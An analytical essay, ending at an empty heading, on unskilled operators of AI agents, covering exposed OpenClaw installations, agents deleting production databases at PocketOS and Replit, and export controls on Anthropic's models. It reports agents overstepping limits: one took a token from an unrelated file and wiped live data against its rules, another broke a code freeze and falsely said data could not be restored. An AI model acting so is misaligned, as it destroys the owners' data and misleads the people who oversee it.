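An AI agent takes instructions in ordinary language, and the model supplies the technical knowledge to carry them out, including much of the tacit knowledge that once separated an administrator from a beginner. A shop owner who has never used a database can ask an agent to set one up, connect it to a website and put both online. The owner gets a working shop the same day, without the months of practice in which programmers learn, often by losing work, why they need backups. The agent won't necessarily make a backup, even if the model's training covered why backups matter,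 and the owner doesn't know to ask for one.

This is consistent with adoption-capacity theory, under which an innovation should spread quickly and widely if it costs little and requires no change in an organisation. A basic agent fits that description. But any safety skill that operators gained by working through the difficulty should disappear along with the difficulty.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab describes such a change at Railway, a company that rents out servers and databases. Railway's customers used to be mostly engineers. He says many now arrive through an agent, and their level of experience varies far more than Railway planned for when it designed the platform. This is one company's impression, without figures, but Railway is well placed to know its own customers.

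### OpenClaw: who left the door open?

OpenClaw is free software that turns an AI model into a personal assistant with access to its owner's files, accounts and messages. An Austrian developer, Peter Steinberger, released it as Clawdbot, renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and settled on OpenClaw by the end of that week. The owner installs it on a home computer or a rented server and connects it to a model from a company such as Anthropic. OpenClaw can then run commands, send email or control a web browser.

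In *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, a study for the security firm Bitsight, Cruz describes a simple setup: the user installs the program and connects a model, and the control panel appears. A suitable server costs about $5. Steinberger had warned that "most non-techies should not install this", and the installer also displayed a warning, but Cruz thinks most users clicked through it. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes a growing group of non-technical users that includes students and office workers.

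Many owners made the control panel reachable from the internet so that they could use their assistant from anywhere. *OpenClaw Investigation* (2026), by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, reports that on 25 January a security researcher found hundreds of exposed control panels, read the passwords and keys that the agents held for other services, and could give the agents commands through their chat windows. It also notes that the software did not require anyone's approval before an agent deleted files or sent data out.

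#### Counting the exposed installations

Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports 21,639 exposed installations on 31 January, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Censys, which scans the internet for security research, searched for web pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control". It did not search for the name OpenClaw, which was a day old, so the count may have missed some of the newest installations.

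Cruz reports more than 30,000 installations, but that total covers 13 days. Bitsight scanned the whole internet once a day from 27 January to 8 February and counted every distinct installation it found on the software's default network port. The total includes servers that were online for only a day or so, and it misses any that used a different port. The two figures therefore do not show that exposure grew by half in a week, and the number online on any one day was probably well below Bitsight's total.

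By counting internet addresses, the security-rating firm SecurityScorecard found OpenClaw control panels at 28,663 addresses in 76 countries, and later more than 40,000 exposed installations (SiliconANGLE, *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits*, 2026). Within days its count had passed 135,000 (Constantinescu, *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, 2026). *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying AI agents, cites reports of about 500,000 by late March. By contrast, the security firm Modat could reach the control panels of only 88 of the 1,487 machines it started from, all of which were announcing the software over the network.

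| Source | Date in 2026 | What the researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modat | 28 January | Reachable panels among 1,487 machines announcing the software | 88 |
| Censys | 31 January | Web pages with either of the two older titles | 21,639 |
| Cruz | 27 January to 8 February | Distinct installations on the default port, over 13 daily scans | Over 30,000 |
| SiliconANGLE | By 9 February | Addresses with an exposed control panel | 28,663 |
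| *ASTELD* | Late March | Internet-facing installations reported from live checks | About 500,000 |

Most of the exposed installations that Censys saw still required a token, a long password that the software generates. Estimates of how many an attacker could have taken over are inconsistent even within one piece of research. SiliconANGLE reports 12,812 vulnerable installations and a share of 63%, while SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gives 35.4%. Dividing 12,812 by the 28,663 addresses gives 45%. The percentages may have different denominators, since one address can host several installations, but the figures support only a rough estimate of between a third and two-thirds.

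#### Defaults or user error?

The same researchers disagree about who was responsible. Censys reports that OpenClaw accepted connections only from the owner's own machine unless the owner changed that setting. But SecurityScorecard, according to SiliconANGLE, found that it accepted connections from every network by default.

They may have covered different kinds of installation. OpenClaw's documentation, *Network exposure*, says the software defaults to local access on an ordinary computer but listens on all networks inside a container, a package that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. Many people run server software in containers, so both findings could be correct. But the documentation describes the software as of October 2026, and the defaults in January may have been different.

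Cruz's walk-through of the setup is better evidence for the early weeks. During setup, owners chose where the program would accept connections. Those who chose wider access and then tried to connect over the internet got an error message that included the setting to get around the problem. After changing that setting, they had to supply a password or token, and the software accepted the single letter "a". Other owners put a second program, a reverse proxy, in front of OpenClaw to pass on requests from outside. Those requests then appeared to come from the owner's machine, which could let anyone access the assistant without a password.

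Owners who followed either route overrode a safeguard, so it is fair to call this user error, but the developer made the error easy. A program with full control of a computer should not accept a one-letter password. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026) calls the software's trust in local connections an architectural flaw. Versions released before the software was renamed OpenClaw could also run with no login, and Bitsight saw people still installing Moltbot after its replacement came out.

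Some owners were at risk without having exposed anything. Until the project fixed a flaw, CVE-2026-25253, a malicious link could make the owner's browser send the token to an attacker, who could then run commands on the machine. MITRE notes that the attack took milliseconds once the owner had clicked. The fault was in the software, since even a careful operator could have clicked the link.

Nobody has measured how many exposures came from each cause. *ASTELD* lists container misconfiguration, cloud deployment and deliberate choice. Cruz found that cloud servers were the most common setting and notes that online influencers had recommended them. On this evidence, owners' choices probably caused most of the exposure on ordinary machines and rented servers, and container defaults caused an unknown share of the rest. The design made exposed installations easy to take over. The AI model contributed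 little to the exposure or the ease of takeover, although a model that follows instructions hidden in an email creates a separate danger.

Users also report problems with permissions. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) found 521 instances of security weaknesses in 162 Reddit posts and 180 reports on the project's software repository. Failures of access control made up 35% of them. One user had connected the assistant to Discord and Telegram, and it began sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Another woke to find that the agent had been repeating a failed task for six hours and had used about two million tokens, the units of text for which model suppliers charge. Akhond and colleagues treat these as reported concerns and did not confirm that each fault was real. Replies to the Reddit posts contained 543 suggestions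 for reducing the risks, most often to give the agent less access, so some of OpenClaw's users had the safety skill that others lacked.

### PocketOS: nine seconds

PocketOS is a small company whose software runs bookings, payments and vehicle records for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, the date given by the AI Incident Database, an AI agent deleted the company's production database, the live one that customers depend on. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Jer Crane, described the accident the next day in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

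The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. When its credentials did not match, it set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the company's data. It searched for a token that would allow this and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses and did not know it could also delete data. The agent sent one command, and nine seconds later the production volume was gone, along with the backups Railway kept inside it.

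Crane restored the company's data from a three-month-old copy. When people arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct them from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway had separate off-site backups of the newer data, kept in case of disasters such as a data-centre failure. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway had recovered the database by 27 April, apparently in full. Abdelwahab writes that the customer got all its data back, and 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that Crane agreed. The damage was therefore a few days of disruption, although many people who read the original post may still believe that PocketOS lost three months of records.

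The recovery also depended on how the agent had deleted the data. In a Railway forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased a database by running a command inside it asked for the same help. The customer was told that the cases were very different, because at PocketOS the agent had deleted the whole volume and Railway kept a snapshot for such events. If the agent had erased the data from inside the database instead, Crane might have lost more.

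#### Whose failure was it?

The model's failure was the clearest. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and its instructions prohibited destructive steps without a request. It assumed, without checking, that the volume belonged only to the staging environment. It also treated a missing credential as an obstacle to get around, much as the agents in *Agent Meltdowns* did with everyday errors. Crane quotes a "confession" in which the agent lists the rules it broke. The list matches what happened, but models produce such explanations afterwards, on request, so it is poor evidence of why the agent acted.

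Railway had given its customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its website, but no time to undo the same deletion sent by a program. It closed this gap within days. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited at all, but Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including one restricted to a single project and environment. He concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. None of the types he lists limits the holder to particular operations, such as changing web addresses, so Crane was partly right.

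Crane ran a software company, paid for a leading model and had written safety rules for it, so he was hardly a novice. Still, a more careful operator would have stopped the agent from reading files it didn't need. They would also have kept a recent backup with another supplier, because Railway had documented that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Crane thought the agent was working in staging and didn't realise he had given it access to production, so the Freedom of the Press Foundation somewhat misdescribes the mistake when it puts part of the blame on the decision to give an agent that access.

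By the test in the first section, this was at least partly an accident by an unskilled operator, since a competent one using the same agent and host would probably have lost very little. But Railway bears more of the responsibility, because it knew what its tokens could do and one change on its side could protect every customer, including those unaware of the danger.

### Replit: an instruction that didn't bind

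Nine months earlier, in July 2025, a Replit agent deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software founders. Lemkin was trying out Replit, which lets people build applications by describing what they want. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was not supposed to change anything. After the deletion, the agent told him that he could not restore the old version, but he tried and it worked.

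The operator's share of the blame is smaller here. Lemkin had given the right instruction, and Replit sold its product to people who couldn't be expected to know that a model may not follow instructions. Replit supplied both the agent and the database, so there was no other company to blame. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible (Fortune, 2025). Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones only after the deletion, although professional programmers have taken this precaution for decades.

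In both cases, the live data's only protection from the agent was a written rule. An experienced engineer would want a barrier that works even when the agent ignores the rule, such as an account without permission to delete. Lemkin and Crane could each describe the behaviour they wanted, but neither found out that they had not enforced it until the data disappeared.

Operators outside the software business have had similar accidents, according to press reports. An agent that was supposed to renumber pages deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes (Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*). Before agents, renumbering pages would not have put the notes at risk. Another agent reportedly wiped the finished edit of a television series weeks before its release (Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly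 deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*).

### The case that AI spreads slowly where it matters

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think a strong filter remains. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats inventing a method, developing products, deciding to use them and spreading them through society as separate stages. Models may improve quickly, but people and institutions take much longer to change how they work. Electric power took about 40 years to show up clearly in productivity figures because factories first had to change their layout and working practices.

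Narayanan and Kapoor expect the delay in adopting AI to be longest where errors are dangerous, and they predict that adoption there will remain slow. They had earlier examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on simple statistical techniques that were decades old. The two attribute much of this to safety, since it is hard to test a complicated model for every situation that may arise, and regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration enforce caution.

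They also warn against mistaking availability for use. In August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Similarly, OpenClaw was installed tens of thousands of times in two weeks, which is very fast growth for software, but many of those installations may have been experiments on empty servers that their owners soon forgot.

However, one of the essay's examples shows a weakness in the filter. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had done well in Epic's own tests, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed staff with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor use this to explain why caution is necessary, but the tool was already being used on patients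 when outsiders discovered how badly it performed.

The events of 2026 suggest a larger gap. Regulators and hospital committees review products that somebody proposes for a dangerous purpose, but OpenClaw had no particular purpose, and an employee could connect it to a work mailbox without asking anyone. Cruz found installations on networks belonging to healthcare, financial, insurance and government organisations. This suggests that agents had reached some of these networks within weeks, in some cases perhaps without the knowledge of the people responsible for safety. Nobody can tell from an internet address whether an assistant was handling patient records or a technician's calendar, so the finding doesn't show that hospitals had adopted agents for medical work.

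PocketOS had no such gatekeeper either. Nobody classes car rental software as safety-critical, and the agent was not supposed to touch the live system. Its use became high-consequence when it found the token. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about tasks that people choose to hand over to AI, but an agent with broad permissions can take on a more dangerous task than the one its owner chose.

Their argument still holds for much of the economy. A hospital that needs two years to approve a diagnostic model is unlikely to let an improvised agent adjust medication in the meantime, and none of these cases involves a hospital doing so. But many accidents can happen even if adoption is slow on average, because accidents depend on the number of careless operators, not their share of the total. If cautious institutions wait, the early adopters will also tend to be less cautious than average. Difficulty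 still keeps unskilled operators away from work that requires someone's approval, but it does much less to deter them where anyone with a spare laptop can start an agent and give it their passwords.

### Why the incidents cannot give a rate

None of these reports includes the total number of uses, so we can't calculate a rate of harm from them. As an invented example, suppose agents delete one important database a month. If they work near such databases a million times a month, the risk per use is one in a million. If they do so only 1,000 times, the risk is one in 1,000, which most companies would be foolish to accept. The news coverage would look the same in both cases. The counts of OpenClaw installations don't solve the problem, because they measure how many installations were visible, not how many owners were harmed. Dividing the 162 security posts that Akhond and colleagues kept by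 the more than 25,000 they collected wouldn't give a rate either, because people don't post at random.

Publicity also affects which cases become widely known. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days, helped by a dramatic confession and a deletion that took nine seconds. Fadilpašić (2026), in *I broke something*, reported a similarly dramatic case in which a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised. The Railway customer who ran the database of a children's science education business got only a forum thread. An agent that slowly introduces errors into a firm's accounts would make an even less appealing story, though it might do more damage.

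The sources for these stories also have interests to protect. Crane had consulted lawyers by the time he published his account, and Railway's account of the accident is also an advertisement for its safer tools for agents. The two accounts agree on the command and the recovery, so those facts are fairly secure, but they differ on the tokens, which affect who was to blame.

Published incidents probably also underrepresent the least skilled operators. Crane could trace the deletion to a single command and a particular token because he understood his own systems. A beginner might notice only that some files had gone and blame the computer, or not notice at all. A collection of published incidents can therefore make accidents seem to happen mainly to software founders. The companies that host the agents and databases are better placed to count accidents, because they can see how often agents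 send destructive commands and how often customers then ask for their data back.

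## Can export controls tell a competent user from an incompetent one?

If difficulty no longer keeps unskilled operators away from powerful AI, governments could try to keep it from them by law. For weapons, governments rely heavily on export controls, which require a company to get a licence before it sends listed goods, software or technology to foreign persons or places. Governments wrote these rules mainly to keep technology from their enemies and from anyone who might pass it to those enemies. The same rules could also prevent accidents if the officials who grant licences considered whether the recipient can use the product safely.

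### How a licence decision works

In the United States, the State Department licenses most arms exports. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses and include AI chips. An exporter of these goods first checks whether its product matches an entry on the control list. Entries often set a technical threshold. The exporter then checks whether the matching entry requires a licence for the destination country, and whether the recipient or planned use requires one regardless of country. If a licence is required, the exporter applies to BIS, whose officials consult other departments and can refuse, approve or approve with conditions. They also weigh the risk of diversion, in which the product reaches someone not authorised to have it.

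A US rule on AI chips that took effect on 19 November 2026 contains all of these elements (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

| Element | What the November 2026 rule specifies |
|---|---|
| Item | Advanced AI chips, with related software and technology |
| Destination | New licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand |
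| End user | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China |
| End use | A data centre that gives those companies "significant" computing power |
| Diversion | The reason BIS gave for adding the five countries |

The end-use part is new. Previously, a Chinese company could rent computing power from a data centre in another country without receiving a chip. Under the rule, anyone who sells the chips needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide such companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's speed. Nvidia's H100 chip, from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them. The requirement also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers later. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

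None of the five elements concerns skill in AI safety. If a company headquartered in the US wants chips for a data centre in Malaysia, the new country requirement generally does not apply, although the exporter has to report the deal. A Malaysian company has to apply for a licence, even if it has excellent safety engineers and the US company does not know how to contain a failing AI system.

### Where the recipient's competence enters

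Arms export rules take some account of competence. The European Union's common rules, adopted in 2008, require governments to consider the recipient country's technical capability to use the equipment as one factor in judging the risk of diversion, because a country that buys a weapon it can't operate may be buying it for somebody else. But this capability is only the skill to make the weapon work, which the Iranian unit that shot down flight PS752 had.

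A US presidential directive of 2014 came closer to covering the skill needed to use a weapon safely. Among many factors, it listed the recipient's ability to field, support and "appropriately employ" the weapon. An official could read those words as covering a crew's ability to identify its targets. The EU rules also require governments to consider whether the recipient respects the law of war. Respect for that law overlaps with competence, as the European Court of Human Rights' ruling on MH17 shows. However, governments rarely explain how they weighed such factors in a particular case, so it is hard to know whether doubts about competence have ever stopped a sale.

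For dual-use goods, regulators assess competence mainly as the ability to follow the rules. Under BIS's Validated End-User programme, approved foreign companies can receive certain goods without a separate licence for each shipment. BIS considers a company's record, whether it can comply with the programme's conditions and whether it will accept visits from inspectors. A company could satisfy BIS on all of this and still give an AI agent full control of the only copy of its customer records. The standard questions are about whose side a buyer is on and whether it will keep control of the goods, though licensing officers may well think about accidents in individual cases and can attach conditions to a licence.

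### The AI Diffusion Rule

The US first tried to control AI models through export law in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, covered advanced chips and model weights (a model's trained parameters). *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes its three tiers of countries: trusted allies got streamlined access, countries of concern faced strict denials, and the rest got quotas of computing power.

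For weights, the rule applied mainly on the basis of training computation, with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and it exempted models whose weights were already public. Gupta and Reddie object that such a threshold measures an input to the model, not how people use it or with what effect. They point out that Chinese companies have trained leading models on chips that complied with US controls, and that the Ukrainian military uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. They argue that officials chose computation because it is easy to count.

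The objection concerns weapons, but it is at least as strong for accidents. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data needed only a token with excessive permissions and a single command, which a much weaker model could have sent. The threshold cannot help predict who will have an accident, because an operator's carelessness has no connection with the number of operations used to train the model. It has some bearing on how bad an accident could be, since a larger model may be able to do more damage.

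The rule never had a real test, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it, citing the burden on industry and the damage to diplomatic relations. In December 2025 the administration allowed sales of powerful Nvidia chips to approved customers in China. The entry for model weights stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until BIS removed it with the November 2026 rule, by which time the government had found a quicker way to control a model.

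### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against dangerous uses, especially cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

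On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring it from providing either model to any foreign person without a licence. This covered foreign nationals living in the US and Anthropic's foreign employees, although the legal definition of "foreign person" excludes permanent residents. The letter was an "is-informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. According to Just Security, Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

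The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said it made a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique was narrow, and after two weeks of tests it reported that several less capable models could find the same software flaws. CEPA, a policy institute, notes that both the US and the UK had reviewed Fable 5 before its release. The government was concerned that capable enemies would get a tool for attacking computer systems, and neither side was worried about careless users.

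#### The two legal grounds

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two grounds Commerce gave. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on "military-intelligence" end uses and end users, which allows BIS to require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

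The second ground fits the order badly. The regulation concerns a short list of countries, but Commerce used it to require a licence for every foreign person. A Canadian programmer therefore needed a licence because of a risk that Commerce had tied to countries such as China. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but they call a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

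#### Is a conversation with a model an export?

Fable 5 ran on computers that Anthropic controlled or rented. A customer in Toronto sent it text and got text back, but never received a copy of the model. Treating this as an export was new. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that said using software remotely over the internet was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS power over remote access. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

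In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the lawyer Rozenshtein (2026) separates three things the government might have wanted to control: the weights, the dangerous content the model can produce, and any access to the running model. The weights fit most easily under export law, but ordinary users never receive them, so controlling them would affect only some of Anthropic's foreign staff. The content is a more promising target, because US regulations define "technology" to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. Rozenshtein thinks the order was at least plausibly legal on such grounds, although he doubts that access alone is an export.

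When he wrote this, the letter was still secret. Bloomberg published it the next day, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter named the two models themselves and no particular kind of output. This made the argument from dangerous content much weaker, and Commerce needed to show that access to a model counts as "release" of the technology. In a 2016 rule, BIS had said that potential access to technology is not in itself a release.

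Commerce's best reply would probably be to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic itself had accused Chinese companies of doing this. A user who can copy a model's abilities through its answers has, in a sense, received the technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this with ordinary software. An expert can, with effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, but US rules don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the US as an export. On that comparison, the chance that a few users will distil a model is a weak reason to treat every conversation as a transfer of technology.

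#### Why everyone lost access

The order also covered foreign nationals in the US, so blocking foreign countries would not have been enough to comply. An internet address or a credit card can suggest where customers are, but neither reveals their citizenship. Anthropic would have had to check a passport or residence permit for each user before the next message. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time and that the order took effect at once, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

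Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the company's objection to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow bypass. The UK's AI Security Institute, a leading tester of frontier models, lost access while it was evaluating these two, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Rozenshtein had warned that a control on weights could also keep Anthropic's foreign researchers from fixing the problem that worried the government. In both cases the order excluded people who were unusually well qualified to find the models' faults, because of their nationality.

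#### The exemption, the withdrawal and the lawsuit

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter. It exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter left the requirement in place for Fable 5, the model designed for general use, which remained unavailable to everybody.

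This is reasonable if the government cared more about who was using the model than about the model's safeguards. The exemption came closer than any other step in the affair to choosing users by competence, because an organisation that defends a power grid probably has staff who can notice and contain a failure. But the organisations' competence has to be inferred from their work, since neither the government nor Anthropic described a test of safety skill that they had passed.

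Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 was available again on 1 July. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports the terms of Lutnick's letter. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic had also trained a new filter to block the technique Amazon's researchers reported.

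In the meantime, on 23 June, one customer had asked a federal court in Washington, DC, to cancel the order. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, relied on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. The company argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), other legislation. It also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which US sanctions law protects from certain controls.

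Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, confirms in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that Legion dropped the case once it had access again. No judge ruled in that case on whether access to a hosted model is an export, so Commerce could send another such letter and have the same argument again.

### China's draft list and the duty already in force

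China's government took a different view of hosted access four months later. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes additions to the country's list of technologies that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. The commerce ministry's text (商务部, 2026) covers 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI and the rest biomedicine and solar power. The AI entries relate to large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The ministry invited comments on the draft until 15 November.

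China's commerce ministry would ban the export of 14 of the 40 technologies and require a licence for the other 26. The ban would cover technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and the licence requirement would cover AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities. Most entries have specific technical thresholds, a ministry spokesperson said in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), an interview published by China's state broadcaster.

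A separate part of the announcement took effect immediately. Until the final list comes into force, companies must register with the ministry before they export any technology on the draft list, even if they had already begun the export. This applies when a company sells the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign ownership or control. The company must report the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected price. It only has to inform the ministry, and the announcement sets out no grounds for refusing a registration. On the form the ministry describes, companies give basic information about the recipient, which is enough to identify a rival but not to judge whether the recipient has the skill to use the technology safely.

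The two governments differ most on access over the internet. The spokesperson said that letting foreigners use a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface would not count as exporting it, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua. Installing the model on computers abroad would be an export, but a company could get an automatic licence if it installed the model on its own cloud servers there, where the ministry considers the risk easier to control.

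The distinction between hosted models and copies on a customer's own machines is useful for preventing accidents, though the ministry did not draw it for that purpose. Suppliers keep control of a hosted model, but may not know when something goes wrong with a copy they have handed over. Under the Chinese proposal, the government would review the transfers that are hardest to undo and leave the rest to the supplier, whereas the US directive applied to every conversation with a foreigner. But the Chinese approach depends on suppliers watching their customers, and it doesn't require them to check whether those customers can use the model safely.

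### Nationality as a test of skill

The US directive sorted people by nationality. The November rule sorts companies mainly by location and the home of their parent company, and the Chinese rules apply to transfers abroad. None of them stops an operator at home from being careless. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality in June, Jason Lemkin, the American investor whose database a Replit agent deleted, could have kept using Fable 5, but the UK's AI Security Institute would still have lost access.

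Nationality is a poor test of skill, as a made-up population of one million operators illustrates. Suppose that 30% are domestic and that 10% of both domestic and foreign operators are skilled. As in the first section, 1 in 1,000 skilled operators and 1 in 100 novices fail each year. The last row of the table assumes a test of safety skill that passes 90% of skilled operators and 10% of novices.

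| Who may use the model | Skilled operators | Novices | Expected accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100,000 | 900,000 | 9,100 |
| Domestic operators only | 30,000 | 270,000 | 2,730 |
| Those who pass the skills test | 90,000 | 90,000 | 990 |

The nationality rule prevents 70% of the accidents, but only because it excludes 70% of the applicants. A lottery that admitted 30% of applicants at random would prevent just as many. The accident rate among those admitted stays at 0.91%. The skills test prevents more accidents and lets three times as many skilled operators keep the model.

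The example assumes that skill is equally common everywhere, which is surely not quite true. A country with strict regulators and experienced engineers may have fewer careless operators, so an applicant's country could be weak evidence of competence. That evidence could not inform decisions under the US directive, which treated Canada and North Korea alike. Country tiers like those in the AI Diffusion Rule could in principle do better, but the US government assigned countries to tiers by how much it trusted them, and a trusted ally can still have many inexperienced operators.

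BIS could add questions about safety skill to its licence applications, such as whether an applicant has restored a backup recently, or who can stop an agent in the middle of a task. This would be practical for a few large transfers, such as a copy of a frontier model's weights for a foreign government, but not for ordinary customers. BIS has recently handled about 40,000 applications a year, and at that pace it would take 25 years to assess one million operators. The supplier, or somebody it trusts, would have to run any test at that scale.

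### The case for controls anyway

Supporters of export controls can accept all of this and still want to keep them. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips at the State Department and the White House, makes their case in an interview with Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*. He argues that AI rules are difficult to write, and that a government can take the time to get them right if other countries are far behind but will rush and make mistakes if they are close. He considers the June directive one of those mistakes. He complained that Canadians could not use the American models while loopholes let the chips used to make such models reach China.

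Delay does prevent accidents while it lasts. In the example, shutting out foreign operators is crude, but it prevents 6,370 accidents a year if those operators stop using AI. However, CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* argues that strict US controls push buyers towards other suppliers and encourage other countries to develop alternatives, as happened with night-vision equipment and commercial satellites. If three-quarters of the excluded operators switched to another model and had accidents at the same rate, the rule would prevent only about 1,590 accidents a year, and fewer if that model had weaker safeguards.

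Encryption is a discouraging precedent. In the 1990s the US restricted exports of strong encryption, so American companies made deliberately weak versions of their software for foreign customers. The government largely abandoned the restrictions around 2000, but many websites continued to support the weak versions. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them, which put Americans at risk too. Export controls on AI might cause similar harm if they leave foreigners with less safe models, rather than just less capable ones.

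The argument from leverage is more convincing. Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, reports an interview with the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who said Anthropic was under export controls within two hours of refusing to withdraw Fable 5. He considered the controls an appropriate way to deal with AI companies that don't cooperate. The settlement of 30 June supports him, at least on effectiveness, because the government obtained commitments on monitoring and reporting that no general law entitled it to demand. Those commitments cover how Anthropic deals with all its users, including Americans.

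A government could use the same leverage to prevent accidents, for example by allowing exports of an agent only if it can't delete data by default or if the supplier lets every customer undo deletions. Conditions like these would protect novices without requiring anyone to identify them. However, the reported conditions on Anthropic were about security flaws and malicious activity, and the Chinese announcement includes no proposed conditions about careless use.

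Leverage without published standards creates its own problems. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Rasser (2026) similarly complains in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the US has no standard process for judging a model's security risks and no proportionate remedies when it finds a problem. Other developers learned in June that a single report of a bypass could lead to their best product being pulled from the market within hours. Some may respond by investing more in safety, but others may become reluctant to let outsiders test their models or to report what they find.

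### Once the weights are public

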